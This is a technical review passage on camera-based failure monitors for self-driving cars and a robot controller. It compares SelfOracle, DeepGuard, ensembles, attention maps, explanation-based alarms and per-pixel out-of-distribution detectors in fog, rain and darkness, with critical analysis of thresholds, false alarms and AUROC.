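1. An autoencoder learns to rebuild images from normal, sunny driving.
2. For each frame, SelfOracle computes the reconstruction error, here the average squared difference between pixel values.
3. Engineers fit a gamma distribution to the errors on the normal images. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F is the cumulative distribution. A share ε of normal frames should then exceed θ.
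4. During a drive, SelfOracle averages the errors of several recent frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds θ. The averaging prevents one odd frame from causing an alarm.

Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution to the errors because a sum of squared Gaussian errors roughly follows one. A gamma distribution takes only positive values and has a long upper tail. For a variational autoencoder (VAE) on one of their datasets, the fitted distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%.

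The theoretical argument for the gamma distribution is loose. Thirty equal and independent squared errors would produce a shape of 15, but an image has thousands of pixels, so the errors of different pixels must be strongly related. In practice, the fitted curve only has to match the observed errors, especially in the upper tail, where the threshold lies.

### The 72 drives

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator. They used three driving models, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, all trained to steer by copying a human driver. Each model drove two laps of each of three tracks (lake, jungle and mountain) in each of eight conditions, at up to 30 miles per hour, for a total of 72 simulations.

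The simulated drives covered eight conditions. One was the sunny weather of the training drives. Four others each added a day–night cycle, rain, snow or fog, and three combined the day–night cycle with one kind of weather. The light and weather changed gradually over 60-second cycles, so each drive included both mild and severe conditions. Rain, for example, varied between 100 and 10,000 simulated drops per second.

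Stocco and Calzana ran the monitor on recorded images after the drives, so it did not intervene in them. They divided the images into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. A window counted as a warning window if it ended 50 frames before a failure, which would leave more than four seconds to react. They ignored the 60 frames after each failure, while the car recovered, and counted the remaining windows as normal.

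A false alarm here is an alarm in a window with no failure to predict, and a miss is a warning window without an alarm. Single steering errors don't count. The recordings contain 765 failures, but the VAE's results cover only 526 because the others came too soon after the previous failure to leave a full warning window.

### False alarms in changed weather and light

The table gives the VAE's totals over the three driving models. The counts of alarms come from the drives with changed weather or light.

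| | Set for 1% false alarms | Set for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, normal conditions | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| False-alarm rate, changed conditions | 5.2% | 11.9% |
| Failures caught | 56% | 77% |
| True alarms | 294 | 405 |
| False alarms | 619 | 1,027 |

At the 5% setting, the VAE almost exactly met its target in normal conditions, but its false-alarm rate was more than twice the target when the weather or light changed. It raised about five false alarms for every two true ones. The stricter setting raised fewer false alarms but missed 44% of the failures. The paper's introduction reports a 1% false-alarm rate alongside the 77% detection rate, but its results table lists 4.6% in normal conditions at that setting.

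The monitor was also in alarm for much more than 11.9% of the time. Stocco and Calzana assume that the first alarm starts a recovery procedure, so they exclude any false alarms that directly follow it. A variant that never raised an alarm was scored on 16,242 normal windows, while the VAE at the 5% setting was scored on only 8,649. If all the missing windows were repeated alarms, the VAE would have been in alarm during about 53% of normal windows, and an average run of false alarms would have lasted more than 20 seconds. Runs of that length are plausible because each weather cycle lasts 60 seconds.

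Excluding repeated alarms makes sense if recovery ends the problem, as when a driver briefly takes over and then hands back control. It makes less sense in rain that lasts an hour, because the next frame will probably trigger the alarm again.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on the driving model. Chauffeur had 121 failures with a warning window, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. At the 5% setting, 20% of the VAE's alarms on Chauffeur's drives were true, compared with about a third on the others. The VAE's false-alarm rate was lowest with Chauffeur, at 9.6%, but there were fewer failures to catch. A monitor that uses only the image cannot adjust for a better driving model, so as driving models improve, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

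Because the totals combine rain, snow, fog and darkness, they don't show whether the VAE handled each equally well. Fog can lower a VAE's reconstruction error, so good results in rain could hide poor ones in fog.

### How early the warnings are

Stocco and Calzana also tested earlier warning windows. Performance fell only slightly, even when the window ended about six seconds before the failure. They caution that the track design may explain this small drop, because the weather worsened gradually and the images were often already unusual long before the car failed.

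The same objection applies to the detection rate. Severe weather makes images hard to reconstruct and also makes the car crash, so a monitor that detects severe weather will catch many crashes without any information about how the car is driving. In ordinary traffic, failures have other causes too. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether unusual front-camera features predicted planning failures in a driving model called VAD. The AUROC was 50.0%, no better than guessing.

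### Good ranking and a poor threshold

Stocco and Calzana built SelfOracle with five kinds of network. Four are autoencoders that rebuild a single image, and the fifth is an LSTM, a sequence network that predicts the current frame from the preceding ones. They also tested the input check from DeepRoad, an earlier system that compares an image's features with those of the training images. AUROC measures how well the scores separate warning windows from normal ones. All figures are percentages, and all except AUROC are for the 5% setting.

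| Method | AUROC | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 92.4 | 4.6 | 11.9 | 77.0 |
| Simple autoencoder | 90.7 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 72.4 |
| Deep autoencoder | 91.1 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 55.9 |
| LSTM | 91.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 9.8 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 86.4 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| DeepRoad | 79.9 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 32.7 |

The LSTM's AUROC is within one point of the VAE's, yet at this setting it misses nine failures out of ten. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the LSTM usually gives higher scores to the windows before a failure, but most of those scores are still below its threshold. The threshold should have produced 5% false alarms in normal conditions but produced none, so the fitted gamma distribution probably overestimated how often large errors occur. A lower threshold would catch more failures but also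 raise more false alarms.

The AUROC values are probably inflated too. A monitor that catches 77% of failures but is in alarm during 53% of normal windows can't have an AUROC above about 88%, so the published 92.4% seems to exclude the repeated alarms as well.

Engineers could correct the LSTM's threshold without any bad-weather data by choosing the value that 5% of normal frames actually exceed. This would not solve the VAE's problem, because its threshold was already accurate in normal conditions.

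### Why a clear-weather threshold does not carry over

The distribution was fitted to reconstruction errors in sunshine, and rain or darkness changes those errors. Suppose light rain makes every error 20% larger. With the gamma distribution from the earlier example, 19% of frames would then exceed the 5% threshold, and almost 7% would exceed the 1% threshold. The false-alarm rate rises proportionally more at the stricter threshold because that threshold lies further out in the tail. The VAE's results show the same pattern, as its false-alarm rate rises about 26-fold at the 1% setting and 2.6-fold at the 5% setting.

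Rain this light may not affect the steering. Stocco and Calzana likewise attribute the additional false alarms to conditions that make the images differ substantially from the training images but are too mild to cause a failure.

False alarms can become less frequent when the weather changes. The convolutional autoencoder's false-alarm rate fell from 2.2% in normal conditions to 0.5% in changed ones. An engineer who knows only the clear-weather rate therefore can't be sure whether it will rise or fall in the rain.

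One possible remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates this for the confidence threshold of an object detector, with a statistical limit on the share of objects the detector may miss. For a monitor like SelfOracle, engineers would need recordings from each kind of weather and a reliable way to recognise that weather on the road. A threshold for "rain" would also have to cover everything from drizzle to a downpour, and could raise far too many alarms in one and too few in the other.

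Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrain SelfOracle, a monitor they had both worked on. They attribute its false alarms mainly to scenes that are too rare in the training images. Their system collects frames that trigger an alarm while the car is still driving well. In one version, driving well means being within 1.5 metres of the middle of the road on two of the tracks and within 0.5 metres on the third. Another version uses the driving model's uncertainty.

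Engineers then retrain the autoencoder, giving more weight to the frames it reconstructs badly, and calculate a new threshold. They don't have to label the frames, because an autoencoder needs only the images. Stocco and Tonella report that this greatly reduces false alarms and that the monitor can still predict failures several seconds ahead.

Retraining makes the monitor's alarms more useful by matching them more closely to what the driving model can't handle. However, a car may stay in the middle of the road through worsening rain for some time before it fails. If the system collects those frames, the autoencoder will learn to accept conditions close to the ones that cause the crash. Engineers would also have to repeat the process for a new driving model, because it may cope with different conditions.

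### Errors caught and accidents prevented

Guerin and colleagues ran 53 pedestrian drives in CARLA, a simulator with detailed city streets. Their monitor stops the car, so the drives can show whether alarms prevent crashes, whereas SelfOracle's test only links alarms to crashes. Even without the monitor, the car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead.

The monitor's contrast check should catch fog and blur, and its check on the detected boxes should catch errors such as a pedestrian suddenly appearing right in front of the car. Of the twelve image faults, smoke, rain, sun flare, brightness and contrast resemble weather or lighting effects. Others imitate camera faults, such as missing blocks of pixels or mixed-up colour channels.

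| | Judged by perception errors | Judged by accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |
| Share of errors or accidents caught | 76% | 50% |

The monitor looks good when judged by perception errors. The object detector is wrong on about 25% of frames, and the monitor catches three quarters of these errors while rejecting few correct frames.

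Most of the errors would not have caused an accident, because the car can still brake in time if the object detector finds the pedestrian in a later frame. The accident figures correspond to eight accidents in the 53 drives without the monitor, and the monitor prevented four of them. With so few accidents, the 50% prevention rate is very uncertain, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84% if the eight were a random sample.

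The loss of availability differs even more, because the first alarm ends the drive. The monitor cuts an average of 176 frames from each 220-frame drive. One example image shows smoke in front of the car but no error by the object detector, and a contrast check might end the drive on such a frame for no benefit.

The accident figures are closer to what an operator cares about, but they depend on how the car responds to an alarm. In the simulation, the car stops instantly, never starts again, and has no traffic behind it. A car that slowed down or waited for several alarms would lose less driving time and might prevent a different number of accidents. The mix of faults is also artificial, so 80% is not an estimate of the driving time lost in ordinary use.

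### A graded response to alarms

Hussain, Ali and Jang (2021), in *DeepGuard*, tested gentler responses, using SelfOracle's version of the Udacity simulator with the same tracks and driving models. Their monitor also relies on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but it responds more strongly as the error grows:

- From 0.05 to 0.059, it waits for the error to fall, and warns the human driver if the error exceeds 0.055.
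- From 0.059 to 0.069, it also slows the car down.
- Above 0.069, where most of the collisions happened, it can apply the emergency brake and hand control to the human driver.

At the 5% setting, the VAE version caught 80% of failures with Epoch, 84% with DAVE-2 and 94% with Chauffeur. The counts add up to 511 true alarms and 963 false ones, a detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. DeepGuard caught more failures than SelfOracle at almost the same false-alarm rate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because DeepGuard has no fixed reaction time, whereas SelfOracle had to raise its alarm more than four seconds before a failure.

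Like Stocco and Calzana, Hussain and colleagues attribute their false alarms to mild rain or fog, which raises the reconstruction error without causing a failure. A better response to these alarms can reduce the harm they do, but it doesn't make them less frequent.

With the VAE, the responses prevented 88% to 91% of the failures that the monitor predicted. Including the failures the monitor missed, they prevented 71% to 85% of all failures, depending on the driving model. These figures are promising, but some of the success would come simply from stopping, since a car that has braked to a halt can't leave the road. Hussain and colleagues don't report how much the responses reduced driving time, so we can't tell whether DeepGuard avoids the 80% loss in the pedestrian test.

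### Simulator studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent driving models still fail often in bad weather. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a driving model with only an ordinary camera succeeded on 48% to 52% of CARLA routes in heavy fog and 51% to 55% in night glare. Even if a monitor could only recognise fog, stopping such a car in heavy fog would be justified about half the time.

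The type of failure also varies with the conditions and the sensors. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested SimLingo, which uses only cameras, and LEAD, which also has radar and laser sensors. On stormy nights, SimLingo had particular trouble staying in its lane and avoiding contact with other objects. In fog at dusk, LEAD's typical problem was blocking traffic, which a monitor that only predicts collisions would classify as safe.

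Newer monitors also use information that an image-based monitor lacks. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) compares SelfOracle with a method that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Each was used to find risky moments in CARLA drives, which the researchers then altered slightly to see whether the car would crash. The path-predicting method exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle and 129% more than choosing moments at random, which means SelfOracle exposed about 66% more than random choice. SelfOracle is therefore still informative, but it can miss danger on a familiar-looking street, such as a car about to cross the road ahead.

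*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trains a monitor on simulated crashes to predict a collision within the next three seconds. The monitor uses the outputs of every stage of Baidu's Apollo driving system, from detected obstacles to steering commands. With a target per-frame false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 15 and 24 percentage points more of the unsafe frames than the best alternative in two scenarios. The drives varied the positions, speeds and timing of other vehicles, so the results don't show whether the false-alarm rate would stay near its target in fog.

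The clearest recent figures by type of weather come from recorded drives rather than a simulator. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that explains its planned path in words. The researchers added fog, noise or lighting changes to the images from 1,996 drives and treated any change in the explanation as an alarm. An alarm counted as correct if the planned path also moved by more than 5 metres, combined over its 64 points, which corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point.

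| Condition | Changed paths caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Severe noise | 63.3% | 27.1% |

As the fog thickened, the alarm missed more of the changed paths and raised more false alarms. A different threshold could not have caused both, so the signal itself must have become less informative.

A path can change without getting worse. In heavy fog, 47% of paths moved by more than 5 metres, but their average distance from the human driver's route rose only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres. The test also compares each explanation with the one for the clear image, and a car in real fog has no clear image.

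## Alarms drawn from the driving model's own signals

A monitor that uses only the camera image raises the same alarm in light fog whether the driving model steers well or badly. A monitor that uses the driving model's internal values and outputs could avoid this. It would not raise an alarm when fog changes the image but hardly affects those signals, which should change if fog disrupts the model.

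These alarms work only if the model's signals stay informative as the image gets worse. In heavy noise, the runway system's logit monitor rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. A good test therefore needs both bad-weather drives that the car handles well and drives in which it fails.

### Disagreement between steering networks

A steering network normally predicts one angle per image, with no measure of confidence. Engineers can estimate its uncertainty by collecting several predicted angles for the same image and calculating their variance.

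Monte Carlo dropout gets several steering predictions for the same image from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but here they leave it on and run each image through the network many times, which gives a slightly different steering angle each time. A deep ensemble instead uses several networks with the same design and training images but different random starting weights.

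Suppose five networks process an image of a foggy bend and output steering angles of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees. The variance is only 0.004, so the fog causes no alarm. In thicker fog they output −4, 0, 2, 5 and 7 degrees. The average is still 2 degrees, but the variance is 14.8. Because the networks were trained on the same images, they could all make the same mistake, such as steering straight ahead when fog hides the bend, and the variance would then be too low to cause an alarm.

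Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both methods with SelfOracle, which measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the camera image. They also included ThirdEye, which uses maps of the pixels that influence the steering. The drives took place in the Udacity simulator with the DAVE-2 steering network, and formed three groups:

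- **Severe weather:** 21 laps with a day–night cycle, rain, snow, fog or a combination, including large changes in light
- **Milder weather:** 30 laps with rain, fog or snow, each at ten intensities from 10% to 100%, without the changes in light
- **Faulty networks:** sunny laps driven by versions of DAVE-2 with deliberate training faults

Grewal and colleagues checked whether each monitor raised an alarm one, two or three seconds before each of the 265 failures in the drives. As with SelfOracle, they set the thresholds by fitting a gamma distribution to scores from sunny laps. Each cell below gives the percentage of failures caught, followed by the percentage of alarms that were correct, averaged over the three warning times.

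| Monitor | Severe weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 | 94 / 96 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 | 94 / 78 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 | 92 / 37 |
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 | 79 / 60 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 | 88 / 24 |

In milder weather, the ensembles caught only slightly more failures than SelfOracle but raised far fewer false alarms. For every ten correct alarms, the ensemble of five raised about one false alarm, SelfOracle about 13, and Monte Carlo dropout nearly 30. Using the model's uncertainty is therefore not enough by itself to outperform SelfOracle.

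According to the paper's abstract, ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. In severe weather, only the ensemble of 50 networks did so. The ensembles of five and ten each raised about 1.4 false alarms for every correct one, more than SelfOracle did.

Small ensembles at least run quickly. The ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 17.7 for the ensemble of 50.

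### Whether the ensembles ignored harmless weather

These results don't clearly show that ensembles raise no alarms in weather the car can handle. Grewal and colleagues write that they counted false alarms on sunny laps, but also that they measured the share of correct alarms in abnormal conditions. If they counted false alarms only on sunny laps, an alarm in harmless light rain would not count as an error. The laps with the lowest weather intensities could settle the question, because the car probably drives well on them and any alarms there would be false.

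It is also doubtful whether the ensembles measured the driving model's own uncertainty. The drives appear to be recordings from an earlier study, while Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for the ensembles. If so, they measured disagreement among networks that weren't steering the car. This matters most when the driving network was faulty, because an ensemble of sound networks doesn't contain the fault. The ensemble may have reacted instead to the unusual view from a car that was already drifting off course.

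The figures are probably somewhat optimistic as well, because Grewal and colleagues tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles, then reported the best ones, each at the threshold that suited it. An engineer would have to choose the configuration and the threshold before seeing any failures. The threshold matters less for ensembles, which did well at every threshold tested.

### Attention maps

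In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) use attention maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle. For an image x and a steering function f, the map is the derivative ∂f(x)/∂x. To make the map less erratic, they add random noise to 20 copies of the image and average the resulting maps. In one example from normal driving, the highest values lie along the edges of the lane, but a few seconds before a failure, many lie in the background.

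The monitor reduces each map to one number. Depending on the version, this is the map's average value, its average change since the previous frame, or an autoencoder's error in rebuilding it. The version based on change caught 99% of failures, and 44% of its alarms were correct, compared with 86% and 31% for SelfOracle. In severe weather, only 30% of the change-based version's alarms were correct, perhaps because falling rain and snow change the map between frames even when the steering is fine.

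In a 2024 comparison by Grewal and colleagues, ThirdEye still caught more failures than SelfOracle, but its share of correct alarms fell to 24% while SelfOracle's rose to 60%. They used the same sets of drives as the earlier study but calculated the length of each time window from the actual frame rate, whereas the earlier study had assumed 15 frames. They also used a stricter threshold for SelfOracle. Because these choices can reverse the result, neither study is strong evidence that attention maps handle weather better than image reconstruction.

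### Signals from a complete driving system

EvoEye, the collision monitor that Cheng and colleagues built for Baidu's Apollo, combines signals from the driving system's object detection, movement prediction, path planning and control stages. It uses the last ten frames and must be trained on examples of crashes, while the steering monitors need only normal drives.

At a target false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, the monitor caught 47.0% of unsafe frames when other vehicles cut in on a highway, compared with 31.8% for the best alternative, a set of safe-distance rules. At an intersection without protected turns, it caught 76.3%, compared with 52.5% for SelfOracle. These results are for the monitor's initial version, before Cheng and colleagues retrained it on scenarios chosen to expose its mistakes.

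On new drives, the false-alarm rate stayed close to its target. The published shares of unsafe frames, of unsafe frames caught and of alarms that were correct imply rates of about 5.1% on the highway and 5.6% at the intersection. However, the weather did not vary between drives.

Fog could also remove the information that EvoEye uses. If Apollo failed to detect a car ahead, the later stages would predict and plan for an empty road. The monitor would then receive consistent signals from all four stages, with little sign of danger.

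Even without bad weather, a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame would flag about 28 frames in a typical safe highway drive, since the drives average about 550 frames. Requiring several warnings in a row would reduce false alarms but also miss more crashes. When a single warning was enough, EvoEye's monitor identified 81.3% of the highway drives that ended in a collision, and SelfOracle identified 97.3%. When Cheng and colleagues required ten consecutive warnings, these figures fell to 34.7% for EvoEye and 12.0% for SelfOracle.

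### Whether internal values add anything

A monitor may not need a driving model's internal values if the model's outputs already contain the useful information. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* tested this on the driving model VAD. A small network trained on VAD's internal planning values predicted large path errors with an AUROC of 86.8%. Another network, given only the car's state, the driving command and the planned path, reached 92.4%, and adding the internal values did not clearly improve on this.

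Part of that success might be circular, because the path error depends on the planned path. The researchers therefore repeated the test with other failures, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road. Internal values again brought no clear improvement. They also brought none in LaneSegNet, a model that maps lanes, where the internal values reached 78.0% and the predicted lanes alone reached 82.5%.

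This did not test the effect of weather, and internal values might be more useful when fog makes the outputs unreliable. *SRP* (2026) studies failure warnings from the internal values of VAD and two other driving models on 220 simulated routes across several towns and kinds of weather. Its main results use thresholds chosen on the evaluation data, so they show how well the signals can work with a suitable threshold, but not whether a threshold chosen in advance would still work when the weather changes.

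### Alarms based on the model's explanation

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation of it. For example, the explanation might be that the car is slowing down because the car ahead is braking. If fog hides the car ahead, the explanation may change to keeping the lane because the road is clear.

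Priyadershi and Frtunikj raise an alarm if even one word differs between the explanations for the original and altered images, because a small change in wording can reverse the plan. One sentence-similarity measure scored two explanations above 0.85 even though one called for keeping distance from a vehicle ahead and the other for keeping the lane because the road was clear.

The table covers all eight kinds of alteration. As before, an alarm is correct if the path also moved by more than 5 metres, combined over its 64 points. Visibility is about 500 metres in the light fog and about 100 metres in the heavy fog. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of all drives in which the path moved without an alarm.

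| Condition | Paths that moved | Moved paths caught | False alarms | Moved paths missed, of all drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 4% |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 19% |
| Darkened image | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 19% |
| Brightened image | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 9% |
| Noise, level 10 | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 4% |
| Noise, level 30 | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 19% |
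| Noise, level 50 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 23% |
| Noise, level 70 | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 26% |

In light fog, most paths hardly moved and few of those drives caused an alarm, which is how a monitor based on the model's own signals should behave. In heavy fog, paths moved more than twice as often, and the share of drives in which the path changed without an alarm rose more than fourfold.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj stress that at least 79% of the explanation-based alarms were correct in every condition. That figure is less impressive under severe noise, where 70.6% of all paths moved, so random alarms would be correct at that same rate, compared with 84.9% for the explanation-based alarms. The difference was much larger in light fog, where 81.9% of the explanation-based alarms were correct, compared with 18.1% for random alarms.

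### Changed paths and worse paths

Darkness, like heavy fog, often changed the path without making it much worse on average. Darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations and moved more than half of the paths, but the average distance from the human driver's route rose only from 2.00 to 2.06 metres, which was not statistically significant. Priyadershi and Frtunikj see this as an early sign that conditions have changed. For an operator who wants alarms only when the driving gets worse, many alarms based on these changes could be false.

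They also describe a movement of more than 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. That would be true if a single point moved that far, but the 5 metres combine the movements of all 64 points. If the two paths separated steadily, a combined movement of 5 metres would leave them only about 1.1 metres apart after 6.4 seconds.

Some of the changes may have little to do with image quality. Alpamayo R1 samples each word at random according to its probability. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used the same random numbers for both runs, but a tiny shift in the probabilities can still change a word, and the path may change with it. This may explain why the weakest noise changed 18% of the explanations while the average error rose by only 0.01 metres. Rerunning the model on the original images with different random numbers would show how often the explanation changes without any fog or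 noise.

### Fluent explanations and failing paths

Under the strongest noise, the explanation stayed the same in more than a third of the drives where the path moved. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the parts of the model that produce the explanation and the path respond differently to poor images. When the image contains little usable information, the explanation can still follow common language patterns and stay fluent, even if it no longer describes the scene. The path depends more directly on the image and has no such fallback.

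The wording doesn't reveal this either, since the model's explanations described the lane ahead as clear with essentially the same confidence for clean and corrupted images. This fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. The study measured explanations and paths but didn't test how the model produces them, so it can't show whether the explanation influences the path or both depend on the same earlier values.

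The hypothesis explains missed changes better than it explains the rise in false alarms. One possible cause of that rise is the fixed limit of 5 metres. If severe noise moves nearly every path, more paths will move by just under 5 metres, and any alarm on them will count as false.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't present the alarm as ready for use in a car. In their open-loop test, the model planned a path from altered images, but the car never followed it. An error therefore couldn't put the car in a worse position and cause further errors, and there were no crashes to count. Speed is another obstacle, since the model took 8 to 15 seconds per input.

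One proposal for doing without a clean copy of the scene is to compare explanations from consecutive frames. This could detect a car driving into a fog bank, but it might miss steady fog, because the model could produce the same wrong explanation in every frame. The other proposal is to train a small classifier to predict from the explanation how far the path has moved.

A monitor could also check the explanation against the path the model plans from the same images. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this approach and notes that the two are hard to compare, because the explanation usually refers to things in the scene, such as the car ahead, while the path is only a list of coordinates. Even a reliable check would miss cases where both are wrong in the same way, such as when the explanation describes an occupied road as empty and the path continues along it.

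### Warning signals inside a robot's controller

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for signs of failure in the internal values of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They used five simulated tasks with 20 attempts at each. In one condition, a black rectangle covered part of the image, as dirt might cover part of a lens. This reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

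They recorded the values at one layer of the model at every step. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, to distinguish the steps shortly before a failure from much earlier ones. For testing, they counted the last 15 steps before a failure as the ones to detect.

In failed attempts with the black rectangle, the best of the three layers tested gave an AUROC of 97.2%. The variation in the robot's chosen action when the image was shifted slightly gave an AUROC of only 49.6%, no better than guessing. Disagreement caused by small changes to the image can therefore be a poor warning, even though disagreement between separately trained networks worked well in the driving study.

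The internal signal carried over only partly to another kind of image fault. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, AUROC fell to 68.9%. They couldn't measure AUROC for altered colours because the robot succeeded in all 100 attempts. They don't explain this result, which is strange given that the robot failed 43 times with unaltered images.

The 97.2% probably overstates how well the signal would work on new attempts. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the formula on separate runs, but both sets shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the formula might partly be detecting a familiar attempt or how far the task has progressed. Mahato and Ren therefore conclude only that the internal values separate the steps after the fact, and do not claim to have predicted failures in new attempts.

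The results also show that a good ranking is not enough for a usable alarm. A warning required two scores in a row above a threshold that 5% of steps with unaltered images exceeded. Even the best layer averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt with unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot often fails even then, but that many interruptions would make it hard to use.

The main reason is that few of an attempt's many steps come just before a failure. Suppose 3% of steps are in this group, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 steps, it flags 27 correctly and about 49 wrongly, so nearly two thirds of the flagged steps are false alarms. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how rare the dangerous steps are.

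Mahato and Ren recommend choosing the threshold on separate data, then measuring false alarms, misses and useful warning time on new starting positions. The robot also needs a safe response to a warning. They tried sending a dummy action, repeating the previous action and ending the attempt, but none of these recovers the task.

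## Finding unknown objects on the road in fog, at night and in glare

Images from a car's camera may differ from the training data in two ways at once, such as lost cargo that the model has never learned to recognise and fog over the whole scene. An OOD detector should mark the cargo and ignore the fog. The aim is the same as in full-spectrum detection, but the detector scores each pixel instead of each image.

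### Scoring every pixel

The monitored model performs semantic segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel. Most studies train it on Cityscapes, which contains street photographs labeled with 19 classes, such as road, car and person. None of the photographs show bad weather. The OOD detector gives each pixel a score, such as the energy score of its logits, and flags pixels whose score exceeds a threshold.

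An object detector, by contrast, outputs boxes only for the objects it detects. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that such a detector can silently overlook an unknown object because training teaches it to treat unlabelled objects as background. Per-pixel scoring gives every part of the object a score, although the score may be too low to trigger an alarm.

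In Lost and Found, a set of photographs with small hazards on the road, the hazards cover about 0.12% of the pixels. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare these pixels are. For example, if an obstacle covers 0.2% of an image and an OOD detector flags 95% of the obstacle's pixels and 1% of the rest, AUROC would typically be 97% or higher, but only 16% of the flagged pixels would belong to the obstacle.

Average precision (AP) reflects this problem better. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and AP averages it over thresholds that catch increasing shares of those objects' pixels. On the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, *OoDDINO* (2025) and an older method, RPL, have almost the same AUROC (99.42% and 99.39%), but their AP is 93.12% and 70.61%.

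AP also depends on how common the unknown pixels are. Random scores would have an AP of about 0.1% on Lost and Found but 14% on RoadAnomaly21, where large objects fill more of the image. AP values from different datasets therefore aren't comparable. FPR95 measures the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged, because pixels on unknown objects are the positive class.

### Small declines in synthetic weather

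Photographs of unknown objects in bad weather are rare, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated images instead in *ClimaOoD*. They started from the label map of a real street scene, which records the class of every pixel. An image generator turned the map into a new picture with the same layout, using a text prompt that specified the weather, place and time of day.

A second network then chose positions for unknown objects on the drivable parts of the scene and set their sizes to match their distance. The generator painted an object, such as a dog or a sofa, into each position. Liu and colleagues selected the 1,200 test images by hand. The images cover 93 kinds of object, six kinds of scene and six conditions (clear, rain, fog, snow, cloudy and night), but not glare.

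Four published methods were tested without retraining. RPL and Mask2Anomaly learn from examples of unknown objects to give those objects high scores. RbA flags pixels it cannot confidently assign to any known class, and UNO adds a class for unknown objects. The table shows how AUROC and AP changed, in per cent, from clear to adverse conditions.

| Method | City streets, AUROC | City streets, AP | Tunnels, AUROC | Tunnels, AP |
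|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 98.1 → 97.8 | 74.0 → 72.0 | 97.4 → 97.0 | 69.5 → 68.0 |
| RbA | 94.5 → 94.0 | 50.0 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.0 | 40.0 → 38.0 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 95.2 → 94.8 | 60.0 → 58.5 | 93.0 → 92.5 | 52.0 → 51.0 |
| UNO | 98.0 → 97.6 | 74.8 → 73.0 | 97.2 → 96.9 | 70.5 → 69.0 |

In Liu and colleagues' published results, AP never falls by more than 2 points in any scene, although they write that it drops by 3 to 5 points in tunnels and at night. They give no separate figures for night. RPL and UNO score about 4 points lower in tunnels than in city streets, but the same gap appears in clear weather. Even a 5-point drop would be much smaller than the drops in some other tests.

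The choice of metric explains only part of this. On city streets, RPL's AUROC falls by 0.3 points, and even its AP, the more demanding measure, falls by only 2 points.

The synthetic weather is probably a larger factor. The generator paints each unknown object into a finished scene, so the object may be easier to see than a real one behind the same fog. Liu and colleagues also preferred images with clear annotations when they selected the test set, which may have removed nearly invisible objects. The adverse results combine several conditions, and including cloudy images, if they did, would make the average decline smaller.

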